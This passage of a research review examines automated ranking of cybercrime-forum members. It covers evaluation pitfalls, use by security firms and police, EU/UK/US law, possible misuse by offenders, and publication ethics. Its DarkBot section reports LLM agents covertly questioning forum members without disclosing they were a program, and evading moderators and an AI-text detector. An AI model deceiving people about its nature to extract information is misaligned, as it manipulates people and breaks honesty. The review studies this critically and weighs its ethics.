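Some errors are systematic, so reading more accounts from the same ranking won't reveal them. Novices who talk a lot are a common false positive. They use much of the same language as key actors, partly because many key actors also ask questions. Among the 113 key actors on HackForums, 45 had "help" among their typical words and 36 had "need", compared with 25 for "crypter" and six for "botnet". A test set should therefore include plenty of people who constantly talk about malware but have never released or sold any, because a set of only key actors and gamers makes the task too easy.

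Forum staff, researchers and undercover police can also look like key actors. Pastrana and colleagues removed the HackForums administrator before their analysis, and Di Tizio and colleagues removed a user with an extreme number of posts who was probably the administrator. Someone would need to do the same when using a program on an unfamiliar forum. Undercover accounts are harder to recognise because their owners try to look like real buyers or sellers. Reviewers who rely on forum posts may wrongly count them as key actors, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

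Members can raise their own reputations with extra accounts or by trading favours. Many of the key hackers whom EUREKHA identified began by giving away tutorials and tools, then used the reputation they gained to make larger deals. Honest sellers and frauds can both do this. Researchers can check how much extra accounts and traded votes affect the ranking by recalculating it without votes from new accounts or from pairs of members who vote for each other. If someone drops from 20th to 2,000th, an analyst should look at who voted for them before trusting their score.

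The most worrying false negatives are experts who post little. *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on Their Technical Expertise* notes that earlier methods generally find the most active and longest-standing members. But its own method has little data on most accounts, since 57% of the 2,321 in its network had only one relevant post.

*Identifying Proficient Cybercriminals Through Text and Network Analysis* (2020) offers a partial solution. It uses topic analysis to remove about 79% of forum users as having little or no technical skill, then measures the centrality of the rest. This finds some people who get a lot of attention despite writing very few public posts. The method helps with experts whom other members have noticed, but it misses any expert among the 79%. Checking a random sample of the removed accounts would show how often that happens.

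Some people involved in cybercrime leave no sign of it in the posts a classifier reads. *Entanglement* (2022) followed three people on a public internet marketing forum whose business had ties to cybercrime by 2017 and 2018. The researchers found no hint of this in the comments they studied, and describe the three as "typical users of the forum". No model that reads only this forum could reasonably flag them. The researchers then looked for members who also took part in cybercrime forums, which is a better approach because it adds new evidence. A test that takes its labels from forum posts would not count these three as misses, so it would overstate the classifier's recall.

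### A checklist for judging a paper or product

- **Base rate.** What share of the test accounts were key actors, and what share is likely on the forum where you will use the program? Recalculate precision with the second number.
- **False alarms.** How many accounts did the program wrongly flag, out of how many? If the answer is "none", divide three by the number of non-key accounts in the test to get the highest plausible rate.
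- **List length.** What is the precision among as many accounts as your team can read, and how does a list sorted by number of posts compare?
- **Time and place.** Did the test use later years, another forum or another language? Did the model see any labels from the forum on which it was tested?
- **Labels.** Which measures or words helped the researchers choose their key actors, and what is the score without them?
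- **Reviewers.** Did the people who checked the results know which accounts the program had flagged, and did they also read a random sample of those it hadn't?
- **Stability.** How many of the top 100 accounts stay there when someone trains the model again on a slightly different sample?
- **Coverage.** Which accounts can't the program score, because they post too little, use another language or do business in private?
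- **A dated trial.** Will the seller of the product provide a list now, so that you can compare it in a year with new evidence and with a simple list from the same day?

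## How threat intelligence teams and police use the results

A company can act on a flagged account without learning who runs it, because it only needs to know which attacks to prepare for. Police usually need a name, so their errors do more harm and they face stricter laws. At least one security company has said it is trying out a ranking of forum members, but public accounts of the main operations against forums in 2025 and 2026 don't credit such a ranking.

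### From a ranking to a warning

Suppose a bank pays a threat intelligence firm to watch underground forums, and the firm's program ranks Dogwood, the invented member who writes working attack code, twelfth on one of them. An analyst first reads the posts behind the score. At a minute each, Dogwood's 36 posts take less than an hour, but Birch's 6,300 would take over 100 hours, so the analyst would have to read a sample.

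The analyst wants to know whether Dogwood wrote the code or copied it, whether buyers complained, and whether the firm's clients use the affected software. The record should include links to the posts, the analyst's reasons and a date for reviewing the decision. If the posts turn out to be pasted news items, the firm drops the account.

Otherwise, the firm starts monitoring. A program collects Dogwood's new posts, a language model summarises them, and the analyst gets an alert when one mentions a product on a client's list. If Dogwood offers code for a flaw in the bank's remote-access software, the firm tells the bank which flaw it is, how credible the offer looks and what to do, such as installing an update and checking for earlier break-ins. The warning doesn't need to mention Dogwood. If Dogwood was bluffing, the bank has lost little, because it should have installed the update anyway.

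Sophos is the clearest public example of a company trying this. Its researchers already read dark-web forums and talk to members. After the expertise study identified 14 "professionals", the company said these researchers would look at whether the results could improve their work, but it has not said whether they did.

### How well language models read the forums

Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, tested the summarising step on more than 700 daily conversations from the forums XSS, exploit.in and RAMP. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, to summarise each conversation and answer questions about it, such as whether someone was selling something. Two people checked the answers. The summaries were accurate 98.8% of the time, and average accuracy across all tasks was 96.23%.

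The checkers noticed that accurate summaries sometimes omitted the one detail an analyst needs. They also compared their own answers with the model's, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Some of the researchers work for Flare, the company whose platform supplied the conversations.

The results varied a lot by question.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone selling something? | 90.9% | 99.2% |
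| Is someone selling access to an organisation's network? | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Is critical infrastructure a target? | 85.2% | 67.6% |
| Are attackers already using the flaw? | 75.0% | 94.1% |

The last question is probably the most urgent for a security team. The researchers had added conversations to make rare answers more common, so precision would be lower in daily use. If the true answer were "yes" for one conversation in 100, about 28% of alerts would be correct. An analyst would have to check every alert, but that is still far less work than reading every conversation.

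Results are much worse on harder questions. In 2026, researchers tested a system built on newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 105 security reports labelled by experts. The system had to name the attack techniques in each report from a catalogue of more than 200. It found 46.4% of the techniques in the reports, but only 19% of those it named were correct. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in either study, so both results probably understate what a firm could achieve now.

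### How early the warnings come

The largest study of early warning is by Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *You Might Have Known It Earlier*. They extracted the names of malware, attackers and other security terms from 88 million posts on 34 forums and from about 75,000 security reports and news articles, all from January 2002 to April 2023. For each term that appeared in both, they calculated the latency:

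$$\text{latency} = \text{date of first report} - \text{date of first forum post}$$

A positive latency means that the forums came first, which was true of 64.69% of the terms. For example, forum members were discussing DarkComet, a remote-access trojan, in 2008, and it became widely known in 2012, when investigators found that the Syrian government was using it to spy on activists. Other terms appeared in reports first. Reports described the Angler exploit kit, a package for infecting visitors to websites, about a year before forum members mentioned it.

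A term's first mention on a forum may come too early to be a useful warning. For terms that first appeared on forums in 2012 or earlier, the median lead over reports was four to nine years, depending on the year, and no security team could prepare for an attack that far ahead. The calculation also leaves out terms that never appeared in a report, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an analyst would have had to sort through.

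Paladini and colleagues found that the forums' lead over reports shrank after 2012, and that since about 2015 most new terms have appeared in reports first. At least part of this decline comes from the method. A term first posted on a forum in January 2005 could first appear in a report up to 18 years later, but at most three years earlier. A term first posted in January 2022 could first appear in a report at most 16 months later, but up to 20 years earlier. The median lead would therefore tend to fall even if the forums hadn't changed. It would be fairer to give every term the same window, such as two years before and after its first forum post.

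*Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (2018) describes a system that detected mentions of Mirai on dark-web forums three weeks before a major attack. Mirai is malware that takes over devices such as internet-connected cameras. The system did not warn of some other incidents.

*TIBlender* (2026) combines posts from ordinary social media. In one case, it produced a report on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 1.9 days before the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws. Victims were already complaining on Reddit, so the report could help only organisations that attackers hadn't reached yet.

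Paladini and colleagues treat all forum authors alike, so their results don't show whether following key actors gives earlier warning than searching for new terms. Researchers could test this with the same data by checking whether accounts flagged as key actors were the first to mention terms that later mattered.

### DarkBot: asking instead of watching

*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) presents DarkBot, which takes part in forum discussions, whereas the systems described so far only read what people post. DarkBot consists of eleven language-model agents that together choose a relevant thread, ask a question, read the replies and decide whether to continue.

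#### What it found out

The first test used 100 old threads from CrimeBB. DarkBot saw only the opening post of each thread, and another language model played the other members. That model could answer only with replies from the original thread, and only when DarkBot asked about their content. The opening posts contained 32.3% of the attack techniques in the full threads, and DarkBot had seen 72.8% by the end, so its questions recovered about 60% of the techniques missing from the opening posts. DarkBot asked 928 questions and found 159 new techniques, or about one for every six questions.

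This mainly shows that DarkBot can ask relevant questions. The original members had posted all this information without prompting from DarkBot, so the test doesn't show whether the bot can get people to reveal something they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

A live experiment gives better evidence. The team wrote 20 opening posts and published each one on both BlackHatWorld, an internet marketing forum, and Dread, a dark-web forum. DarkBot took part in one copy of each thread but not the other. Over seven days, the threads with DarkBot gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of intelligence, such as web addresses or names of tools, than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38). The paper's totals, 223 pieces against 154, would give an average difference of 3.45, so one of these figures is presumably wrong.

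The effect is probably real, but nobody asked follow-up questions in the comparison threads, so a person posting "how does that work?" might have done just as well. The count also treats a well-known tool and details of an ongoing theft as equally valuable.

DarkBot then took part in 104 conversations that other people had started.

| Forum | Conversations | Conversations with at least one reply to DarkBot |
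|---|---|---|
| BlackHatWorld | 33 | 22 |
| Dread | 57 | 16 |
| Two hacking forums, including HackForums | 14 | At most 2, with nothing relevant |

In one of these conversations, someone described the structure of a stolen database and confirmed they could still get into it. A warning based on that could help the victim directly. No forum suspended DarkBot's accounts, and nobody openly accused it of being automated. However, 14 conversations on hacking forums are too few to judge how well DarkBot would work there.

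#### Ethical questions

The people DarkBot questioned didn't know they were talking to a program or taking part in research. Bossi and colleagues argue that asking for consent would have been impractical and spoiled the experiment. Their university's ethics committee approved the study after a hearing, and the university published a general privacy notice on its website. DarkBot stayed out of forums that require payment or an invitation, and out of threads on subjects such as drugs, weapons and violence. The researchers watched the live conversations and ran the models on their own computers.

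Some of the limits were less strict than they sound. The team avoided automated conversations in private chats, but later read the private messages that people had sent to the study's accounts and reported that these included contact details. The team also replaced usernames with codes but released links to the public threads used in the evaluation. Anyone who follows a link can presumably see who answered, unless the thread has disappeared.

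Public questions can also spread dangerous knowledge. If DarkBot asks how an attack works and someone explains, every reader of the thread learns it. The team told DarkBot not to ask for instructions but can't control how people answer. And if many firms ran such programs, forum members might stop answering strangers or start giving them false information.

### Telegram and private channels

Much of the conversation is also moving to places where these methods work less well. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes HackForums as no longer a centre of technical cybercrime, although its discussions still reflect opinion among low-level offenders. Booter services now probably communicate with customers mainly through Telegram. Sandle (2026), in *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream*, connects the move to Telegram with police pressure and offenders' preference for speed and convenience.

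Police have also seized two of the three forums that Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues studied. XSS later returned, but with less trust among its members. After the FBI seized RAMP in January 2026, the security company Rapid7 described a collapse of trust and growing fragmentation among ransomware groups.

Some Telegram communities are easy to read. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy and Khanmohammadi, 2024) collected 53,605 posts from 339 cybercriminal channels in about three months and trained a classifier that recognised malicious posts with 96% accuracy. But finding the right communities is difficult. Some are public and searchable, while others require an invitation link or an administrator's approval (*TeleHunt*, 2026). Researchers usually follow links from communities they already know, so they can miss groups that those communities don't mention.

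The data also contain less information about each person. On a Telegram channel, only the administrators can publish posts, so there may be no reply network for calculating centrality. Channels usually have no forum-style reputation score either, and the owners of booter channels sometimes delete old messages. If Dogwood's only forum post says "message me on Telegram", a program can count that post but has no data on the code, the buyers or the complaints.

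Closed forums cause similar problems. Mischinger and colleagues had only one account on the closed forum they studied, supplied by an industry partner, and a ban would have ended the project. Someone important on a closed forum or in a private group may therefore look unimportant in the data an analyst can get. A ranking based on open forums will increasingly favour people who still need to advertise in public.

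### What police are known to have done

XSS, a Russian-language forum with more than 50,000 members, is the best-documented recent forum case. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors in Paris opened the investigation in July 2021, and French officers went to Ukraine in September 2024. Whittaker (2025) reports in *European authorities arrest alleged admin of notorious Russian crime forum XSS* that a court had allowed the French authorities to monitor a chat server the alleged administrator used. An intercepted message pointed to his identity, and police arrested him in Kyiv in July 2025.

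Of these cases, the one involving LeakBase, a forum for stolen data, comes closest to ranking users. On 3 and 4 March 2026, police in 14 countries acted against the forum and its users. SecureWorld's *LeakBase Dismantled* reports about 100 enforcement actions, with measures against 37 of the most active users. SecHub's *Operation Leak* adds that Europol, the EU's police agency, analysed user activity and linked suspects to victims and evidence.

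Police therefore chose people partly by how active they were, but these accounts don't describe how police measured activity. Anyone with the forum's database could list the most active members by sorting them by number of posts. According to these accounts, police identified people using the seized database, which included private messages and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

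Operation TorNado led to 354 arrests between May 2025 and October 2026. It targeted some forum users and people who had traded on five closed dark-web markets. In *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, Zorz (2026) reports that Europol traced illegal payments on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transfers.

None of these accounts credits machine ranking of forum members, and there is no public evidence that it contributed to these cases. Police may still use it without saying so, since they have good reasons to keep their methods secret. A ranking could have helped them decide whom to watch long before an arrest.

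Most documented links between police and this technology are in research. The crime disclosure study by Hoheisel and colleagues has six authors, two of whom work for the Dutch police. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes a paper by researchers at the Criminal Investigation Police University of China, published that May in the *Journal of Chinese Computer Systems*. The researchers built a system that logs in to Chinese-language dark-web sites and collects material, and trained a model to translate and assess it. Such a model could help police find illegal sites and posts, but Zhang doesn't describe it as a way to rank people.

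### What police could do with a ranking

A ranking would probably be most useful after police seize a forum, when they might have records on 50,000 people but only enough investigators for 100 cases. They would also have private messages, payment records and IP addresses, which most researchers lack. This data could show whether an account with few public posts had many customers.

Investigators could then look for evidence of particular crimes among the highest-ranked accounts. They would still need this evidence for a prosecution, because a high score can't prove that someone sold malware.

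Ranking could also support prevention. After the LeakBase seizure, the US Department of Justice said that authorities had sent prevention messages to the forum's members. Police can send these to everyone without a ranking, but a ranking becomes useful when they have to decide whom to visit. Officers made "knock-and-talk" visits in the LeakBase operation, although The Brussels Times' *Cyber crime forum LeakBase dismantled after Europol operation* (2026) describes them as a way to gather information from suspects.

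There is a strong case for reaching young people early. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* reports that investigators identified a 16-year-old as the main operator of KillSec, a group responsible for almost 1,000 attacks. A warning several years earlier might have spared many victims and given the teenager a better future.

Most rankings identify people who are already important, but prevention needs a program that detects someone moving from the gaming board to the malware board before they have a reputation or many sales. Researchers have little evidence that programs can do this reliably. Police would also need to know whether warnings work. They could warn a randomly chosen half of a group of flagged newcomers, then compare what the two halves do over the next year.

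### The law in the EU

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means using a program to evaluate someone from their personal data, such as their behaviour or interests. The Act's introduction gives nationality, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own.

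The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Such facts include a recorded sale of stolen passwords, but not a high h-index.

Systems outside the ban can still count as high-risk. This category includes tools that police use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. Their makers must use suitable data, document how the system works, keep records and allow for human oversight. Police forces must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system.

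In the EU, data protection law already limits how police can use these results. The Law Enforcement Directive, which member states have written into national law, allows police to process personal data only when a task requires it. They must, as far as possible, separate suspects from witnesses and other people, and facts from personal opinions. They may not let a program alone make a decision that seriously harms someone unless a law allows it and provides safeguards, including the right to have a human step in.

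Companies fall under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets them process personal data for legitimate interests such as network security, but it strictly limits who may keep data about criminal offences. A firm therefore has more to justify when it stores "Dogwood is probably a malware seller" than when it stores "someone is selling code for this flaw".

The AI Act also affects programs like DarkBot. Since August 2026, AI systems that talk to people must generally make clear that they are AI. This rule exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, and the Act doesn't cover systems built solely for scientific research. A security company running its own DarkBot in the EU might not qualify for either exemption.

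### One flagged account under these rules

Suppose police in an EU country run a ranking program and the username Dogwood comes twelfth. They should treat even a username's record as personal data because they may be able to find out who is behind it.

Whether the ban applies depends partly on what the score means. If the program predicts how likely Dogwood is to commit a crime from reputation, vocabulary and contacts alone, police are banned from using it. If it measures influence, the ban might not apply, because being influential isn't a crime. But police who treated a high influence score as a sign of criminality would be doing much the same thing as the ban prohibits.

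An officer then reads the 36 posts and finds that Dogwood sold code to a buyer who said it was for breaking into a hospital. This sale is an objective fact linked to a crime. Attack code by itself would be weaker evidence, because security researchers also publish it. From this point, the police could use AI to help assess Dogwood's involvement, for example by searching for related sales.

It is hard to say whether the first step was legal, because the exception covers assessments that are already based on facts, and the program picked out Dogwood before anyone had found such facts. Police could argue that the program only chose which public posts to read first, and that an officer made the first assessment of Dogwood's involvement. A critic could reply that the program had already assessed every member of the forum. A program that searches for posts offering illegal goods is easier to defend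 legally than one that scores people, because it starts with possible evidence of a crime.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the force would also need records of how the program reached its ranking and an officer with the skill and authority to overrule it. Dogwood's file should keep the score, the officer's opinion and the recorded sale separate. To learn Dogwood's real name, the police would probably need account or connection records from a company, obtained through the procedure national law requires.

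The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The Data Protection Act 2018 sets rules similar to those in the EU directive, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives police more freedom to make automated decisions if they provide safeguards. An officer who secretly befriended Dogwood to get information would need authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

The US has no general federal ban on such predictions either, and police can usually read public posts without a warrant. However, a federal regulation requires reasonable suspicion before anyone adds information about a person to a shared criminal intelligence database that receives certain federal funding. Dogwood's score alone would probably not meet that standard, but the sale to someone planning to attack a hospital probably would.

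### Proportionate triage or mass suspicion

The best argument for ranking is that police can't investigate every member of a large forum, so they have to choose. Without a program, they may choose whoever is loudest, easiest to identify or already known to them. A court or regulator can at least inspect a ranking based on written criteria. Ranking can also protect privacy. After seizing a forum, police hold thousands of people's private messages, and a good ranking lets them leave most unread.

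Critics can reply that a program has to process every member's posts before it can rank any of them. Hoheisel and colleagues point out that members of these forums also discuss music and mental health, and that taking part doesn't by itself imply involvement in crime. Most members will never learn that a program has scored them, so they can't correct a mistake. A list made to choose whose posts to read could also reach border police or other agencies, which may treat it as a list of criminals.

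How police use the list matters more than whether a program produced it. If an officer reads the public posts of 50 highly ranked accounts and drops those without evidence of a crime, the intrusion is small and most accounts flagged by mistake are investigated no further. But police could investigate thousands of innocent people if they try to identify everyone on a list of 21,000 accounts, about as many as EUREKHA's language model might flag on part of HackForums.

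The strictest check should therefore come before police try to put a name to an account. They should need evidence of a particular crime that would justify identifying the account's owner without the score. They should also delete the scores of people they have ruled out, and publish how many accounts they flagged, how many people they identified and how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

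## How offenders could use the same tools, and what limits the risk

Offenders could use a ranking of forum members to choose suppliers, recruit experts or find rivals to rob. For most of these purposes, a ranking would add little to what forums already show their members. The main exception is probably recruitment, because reputation scores often miss skilled people who post little. As of December 2026, there seem to be no publicly known cases of offenders ranking forum members with machine learning, but criminals already use AI to profile the people whose data they steal.

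### Suppliers and recruits

Few offenders do everything themselves. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other data from infected computers. Recorded Future (2025) found that criminals who use it rely heavily on underground forums to recruit collaborators, buy services such as crypting and sell what they steal.

A buyer on such a forum can already see a seller's reputation, read complaints and often pay through escrow. The biggest sellers can also be easy to find. Rapid7 reports that one market offered over 180,000 infostealer logs in the first half of 2025, each containing the data stolen from one computer, and that three vendors dominated the trade. Regular customers could identify those three without machine learning.

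These protections don't stop buyers from getting poor goods. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) describes a study by the security company Flare of 470 forum posts about services that search stolen passwords on request, such as for logins at a particular company. Customers commonly complained of invalid or duplicate passwords. A program could help them by summarising a seller's reviews from several forums and detecting when a banned fraudster returned under another name. These tasks mostly involve reading reviews and linking accounts, so a key-actor score would add little. On a forum full of fraudulent sellers, a score that rewarded frequent advertising could even lead buyers to fraudsters.

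Recruiters have more to gain. Dogwood, the invented expert with a reputation of 40 and two sales, would be near the bottom of any list sorted by reputation but might be near the top of one based on technical expertise. Recruiters could also benefit from a ranking that is far too inaccurate to justify a police investigation. Suppose only ten of the 30 accounts on a list belong to people who can write working attack code. Police who investigated all 30 would needlessly intrude on 20 people, but a recruiter for a criminal group could test all 30, hire the ten who passed, and still save time.

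Pastrana and colleagues want to identify at-risk forum members, some of them young, early enough to steer them away from crime, partly because contact with the criminal justice system can harm their later job prospects. A criminal group could use a list of these members to approach talented newcomers before anyone offered them help. There is little evidence that software can identify such newcomers reliably, which limits both uses for now.

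### Rivals and infiltrators

Forum members are attractive targets for theft because they may hold cryptocurrency and are unlikely to call the police. Some already attack each other, for example by advertising hacking tools that infect whoever downloads them. A ranking could help a thief choose richer targets, but many forums already display members' reputations, and some show their completed deals. On those forums, anyone could see that Cedar, the invented reseller, had made 800 sales. If a forum hides sales, a program would have to estimate them from posts, and many of the accounts it flagged would belong to people who sell very little.

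Extortion is a more serious risk, since it becomes much easier once the offender knows the victim's real name. Combining a ranking with techniques for identifying people would be more dangerous than using either alone. A wrong match could also lead criminals to threaten someone with no connection to the forum. Escrow and fraud blacklists don't protect against extortion, because they only cover deals between members.

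Offenders might also want a program that finds undercover police, researchers and security analysts. It would have the same base-rate problem as a search for key actors. Suppose a forum has 10,000 active members, ten of whom are infiltrators, and a program finds nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 109 people, only 8% of whom would be infiltrators. Most of the others might be novices, who, like infiltrators, ask many questions and sell nothing. The wrongly flagged members could lose their accounts or face retaliation.

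The DarkBot experiment gives some idea of how hard it is to recognise infiltrators. Bossi and colleagues saw moderators suspend other accounts that were obviously automated, but not DarkBot's. They also ran forum messages through a commercial program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written.

| Forum | Average score for DarkBot | Average score for other users |
|---|---|---|
| BlackHatWorld | 6.87% | 27.58% |
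| Dread | 10.75% | 13.09% |

A forum member who relied on this detector would probably have suspected many ordinary users before DarkBot. This was only one detector, though, and a bot that wasn't designed to imitate forum slang, as DarkBot was, might be easier to catch. Requiring members to vouch for newcomers probably protects closed forums better than a classifier would, although someone who infiltrates slowly can earn that trust too.

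### Learning what draws attention

Offenders can also learn from published studies what researchers look for. Pastrana and colleagues published their regression weights, the words most common among known key actors, and the cutoffs for their final filter, and they put their tools online. A forum member with some programming skill could use these to estimate how their own account would score. Forums don't provide comparable information, since a seller's reputation score reflects the opinions of other members rather than how an analyst would assess the seller.

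Knowing what raises a score is of limited use to a forum member, who doesn't know which program a company or police force uses, or what data it has besides public posts. Much of what raises a score also brings in customers, so a seller who became less visible would usually lose business. This knowledge would most help people who don't need to advertise, but most ranking programs already have trouble finding them.

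### AI-written profiles of victims

The closest documented case involves profiling crime victims. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service that the security company Hudson Rock found advertised on cybercrime forums. For each infected computer, the marketplace describes who appears to own it, where that person works and which of their accounts are worth buying. Buyers can search these descriptions in plain language, with requests such as "citrix access to healthcare provider" (Citrix makes software for remote access to workplace computers). They can also filter the results by details such as country, operating system and price.

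One listing offered a computer at a Canadian eye clinic for $10. According to the description, staff probably used it at the front desk. The log contained 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies, and some of the cookies might let a buyer into an account without a password.

Genesis Market, which police took down in 2023, already let buyers of stolen data search by location and type of account. The descriptions are new, and they help criminals find what is valuable in more data than they could read, much as key-actor rankings are meant to help analysts. Reading the 180,000 logs that Rapid7 counted would take 3,000 hours at a minute each. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, says the descriptions help novices recognise valuable data and save experienced buyers time, although buyers still need to check them.

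Hudson Rock matched several of the advertised logs to its own database and found that some came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours, so at least some of the logs are real and recent. But it has not established how much of the data is fresh, and it has not confirmed that anyone completed a purchase or that the operator has tens of millions of logs, as claimed. Hudson Rock also works on infostealers commercially, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

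Criminals also use AI at an earlier stage. Markovic (2026), in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*, describes VOLTA, malware that security researchers at Cisco Talos discovered. It passes stolen data to an AI model, which profiles the victim and ranks what they own. Sims (2026), in *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims*, reports that the model evaluates data ranging from passwords to Uber Eats receipts.

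Both cases show that criminals are willing to let AI sort people by value, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain why no cases involving forum members are known. A more likely reason is that ranking victims pays better. There are far more victims than important forum members, victims have no public reputation score, and a wrong profile may cost the buyer only $10.

Offenders who ranked forum members would have little reason to reveal it, so a case might surface only through a leak or a police seizure. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, describes a leak in which the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to people who carry out attacks for two ransomware groups. The servers held conversations with AI systems, stolen passwords and 46 versions of file-encrypting software. Researchers could search such conversations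 for requests to assess sellers or recruits.

The two kinds of profiling could also overlap. Malware spread on forums infects members' computers, so a marketplace for stolen logs may also contain data about those members. A profile that connected a forum account to its owner's name and employer would be much more useful to an extortionist than a centrality score.

### What researchers release and withhold

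Four studies that used CrimeBB made different choices about what to publish.

| Study | Account details | Code | Misuse the paper discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastrana and colleagues | Withheld | Public | Identifying forum members from their posts |
| Amadou and colleagues (EUREKHA) | Four forum user numbers printed | Public | None in particular |
| Hassane Amadou and colleagues (HADES) | Username masked in an example | Public | None |
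| Bossi and colleagues (DarkBot) | Usernames replaced with codes, but links to threads supplied with the code | On approved request | Social engineering, surveillance and disinformation |

None of the teams may share the CrimeBB data. Bossi and colleagues also withheld a set of training examples they had made from CrimeBB posts, because releasing it would have indirectly shared part of the archive.

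#### Ethics review

Pastrana and colleagues had approval from their department's ethics committee. They did not ask forum members for consent, because doing so would have required identifying the members first. They justify this by citing guidance from the British Society of Criminology, on the grounds that the data are public and that they study collective behaviour without trying to identify particular members.

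That argument fits the part of their study that tracks how key actors' interests change over the years, which is research on collective behaviour. It fits the search for new key actors less well, because that search produced a list of 80 individual accounts, and the paper suggests that security firms and intelligence agencies could be interested in monitoring these accounts. Amadou and colleagues likewise say they analyse collective behaviour without targeting individual users, but EUREKHA's purpose is to pick out individual users. Both teams could reply that an account is not a named person. This is a reasonable defence of their own work, but it offers less protection against others who use the same method and want to identify the people behind the accounts.

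The DarkBot study rightly went through a more thorough review, because its program talked to people. The team wrote a data protection impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks and how to reduce them. The university's data protection officer approved the plan before it went to the ethics committee. The team also had a policy of reporting serious harm it came across. When someone described using Google's Gemini model to create GitHub accounts in bulk, the team told both companies.

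The HADES paper has a much shorter ethics section. Hassane Amadou and colleagues say that they used only public posts, signed a data agreement and had no contact with forum users, but they don't discuss how others might use the program. CrimeBB requires ethics approval for every project, so the team presumably had it. But approving a study doesn't necessarily mean approving everything the researchers later put online, so committees could also ask to see plans for releasing code and models.

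#### Account details in published papers

Amadou and colleagues say they omitted specific user details to reduce risk, but their paper includes a table of four accounts they call key hackers. The table gives each account's forum user number and describes its activity and what it offers. A user number can identify an account just as a username can. The table could help a recruiter or thief choose a target. If any label is wrong, the researchers have publicly accused someone who may never see the paper.

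The table would have been just as informative with the accounts labelled A to D. Rounding the numbers would also make the accounts harder to identify, because exact thread and post counts can be enough to find an account on a forum that displays them.

Masking the username isn't always enough either. The HADES paper hides it in an example of an account's text, but the text still appears to contain a handle. Forum members often sign their tools and tutorials, so researchers need to check the contents of posts as well as the author field. Paraphrasing is safer than quoting because anyone can search for an exact quotation. The thread links supplied with DarkBot's code also make posts easier to trace.

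### Open or restricted code

The best argument for releasing code and data is that others can find mistakes. With the original files, someone could probably work out in an afternoon why EUREKHA's training and test scores are identical, or why HADES's group sizes are suspiciously regular. Open code also lets small companies and universities use methods that only large firms could otherwise afford to develop.

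Public code has led to less checking than this argument suggests. No one outside the project seems to have re-tested EUREKHA yet, partly because the code is of little use without forum data and labels.

For the same reason, EUREKHA's code is not very dangerous by itself. An offender would first have to copy a forum and label accounts, which could take months. HADES needs no labels and uses free language models, so an offender who had copied a forum could run it more easily. But its groups mix experts with beginners, so they would be a poor way to find suppliers.

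Trained models call for more caution than code, because someone with a working copy of EUREKHA's model could score accounts without labelling any. The model might also reveal some of its training data, since its training text included usernames, which language models can memorise. Someone who entered a username might then learn how the researchers had labelled that account. Nobody seems to have tested this on EUREKHA, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a trained model as carefully as the list of labels.

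Restricting access makes most sense for DarkBot, because it needs no labelled accounts and could be used to question people anywhere online, including those with no connection to crime. Anyone who wants the code, or the model the team trained to write in forum slang, must describe the intended use and justify it ethically. These conditions should stop casual misuse but are unlikely to stop a skilled programmer, because the paper describes all eleven agents and names the free models they run on.

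Another drawback of the request system is that the researchers decide who may check their work. An independent body would be better placed to decide. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre already decides who can use CrimeBB, and it could hold labels and trained models under the same agreement. It could also run other teams' programs on a private set of labelled accounts and return only the scores. Researchers could then compare methods fairly without anyone distributing a list of supposed criminals.

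### Which safeguard addresses which misuse

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding names, user numbers and exact quotations | Choosing people to recruit, rob or extort directly from a paper | Someone who can repeat the study |
| Data-sharing agreements | Using a large archive to identify people or score their old posts | Forum staff, and members who copy the pages themselves |
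| Withholding labels and trained models | Scoring accounts without months of labelling, or extracting the list from the model | Someone willing to label accounts |
| Releasing code only on request | Running a ready-made program such as DarkBot | A programmer who rebuilds it from the paper |
| Keeping a company's or police force's exact settings private | Learning what draws attention | Someone who infers the settings from published research |
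| Ethics review | Careless harm by the researchers themselves | Anyone who doesn't need a university's approval |

Withholding account details is the easiest safeguard to justify, since it barely hinders other researchers. Readers can judge a method without knowing which accounts it flagged, and those who need the details can ask for them under an agreement.

Data-sharing agreements also seem worth the effort. The lack of known breaches at CrimeBB is only weak evidence that they work, because the Centre might never learn that someone had used the archive to identify a forum member. The agreements matter most for posts that have since disappeared from the forums, because offenders can no longer collect those themselves.

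Academic safeguards don't affect the people who run a forum, because they already have its private messages, connection records and deleted posts. Anyone who obtains a leaked database may have them too. On a forum with recorded contracts, an administrator could find the busiest sellers without a graph neural network by sorting sellers by their number of contracts.
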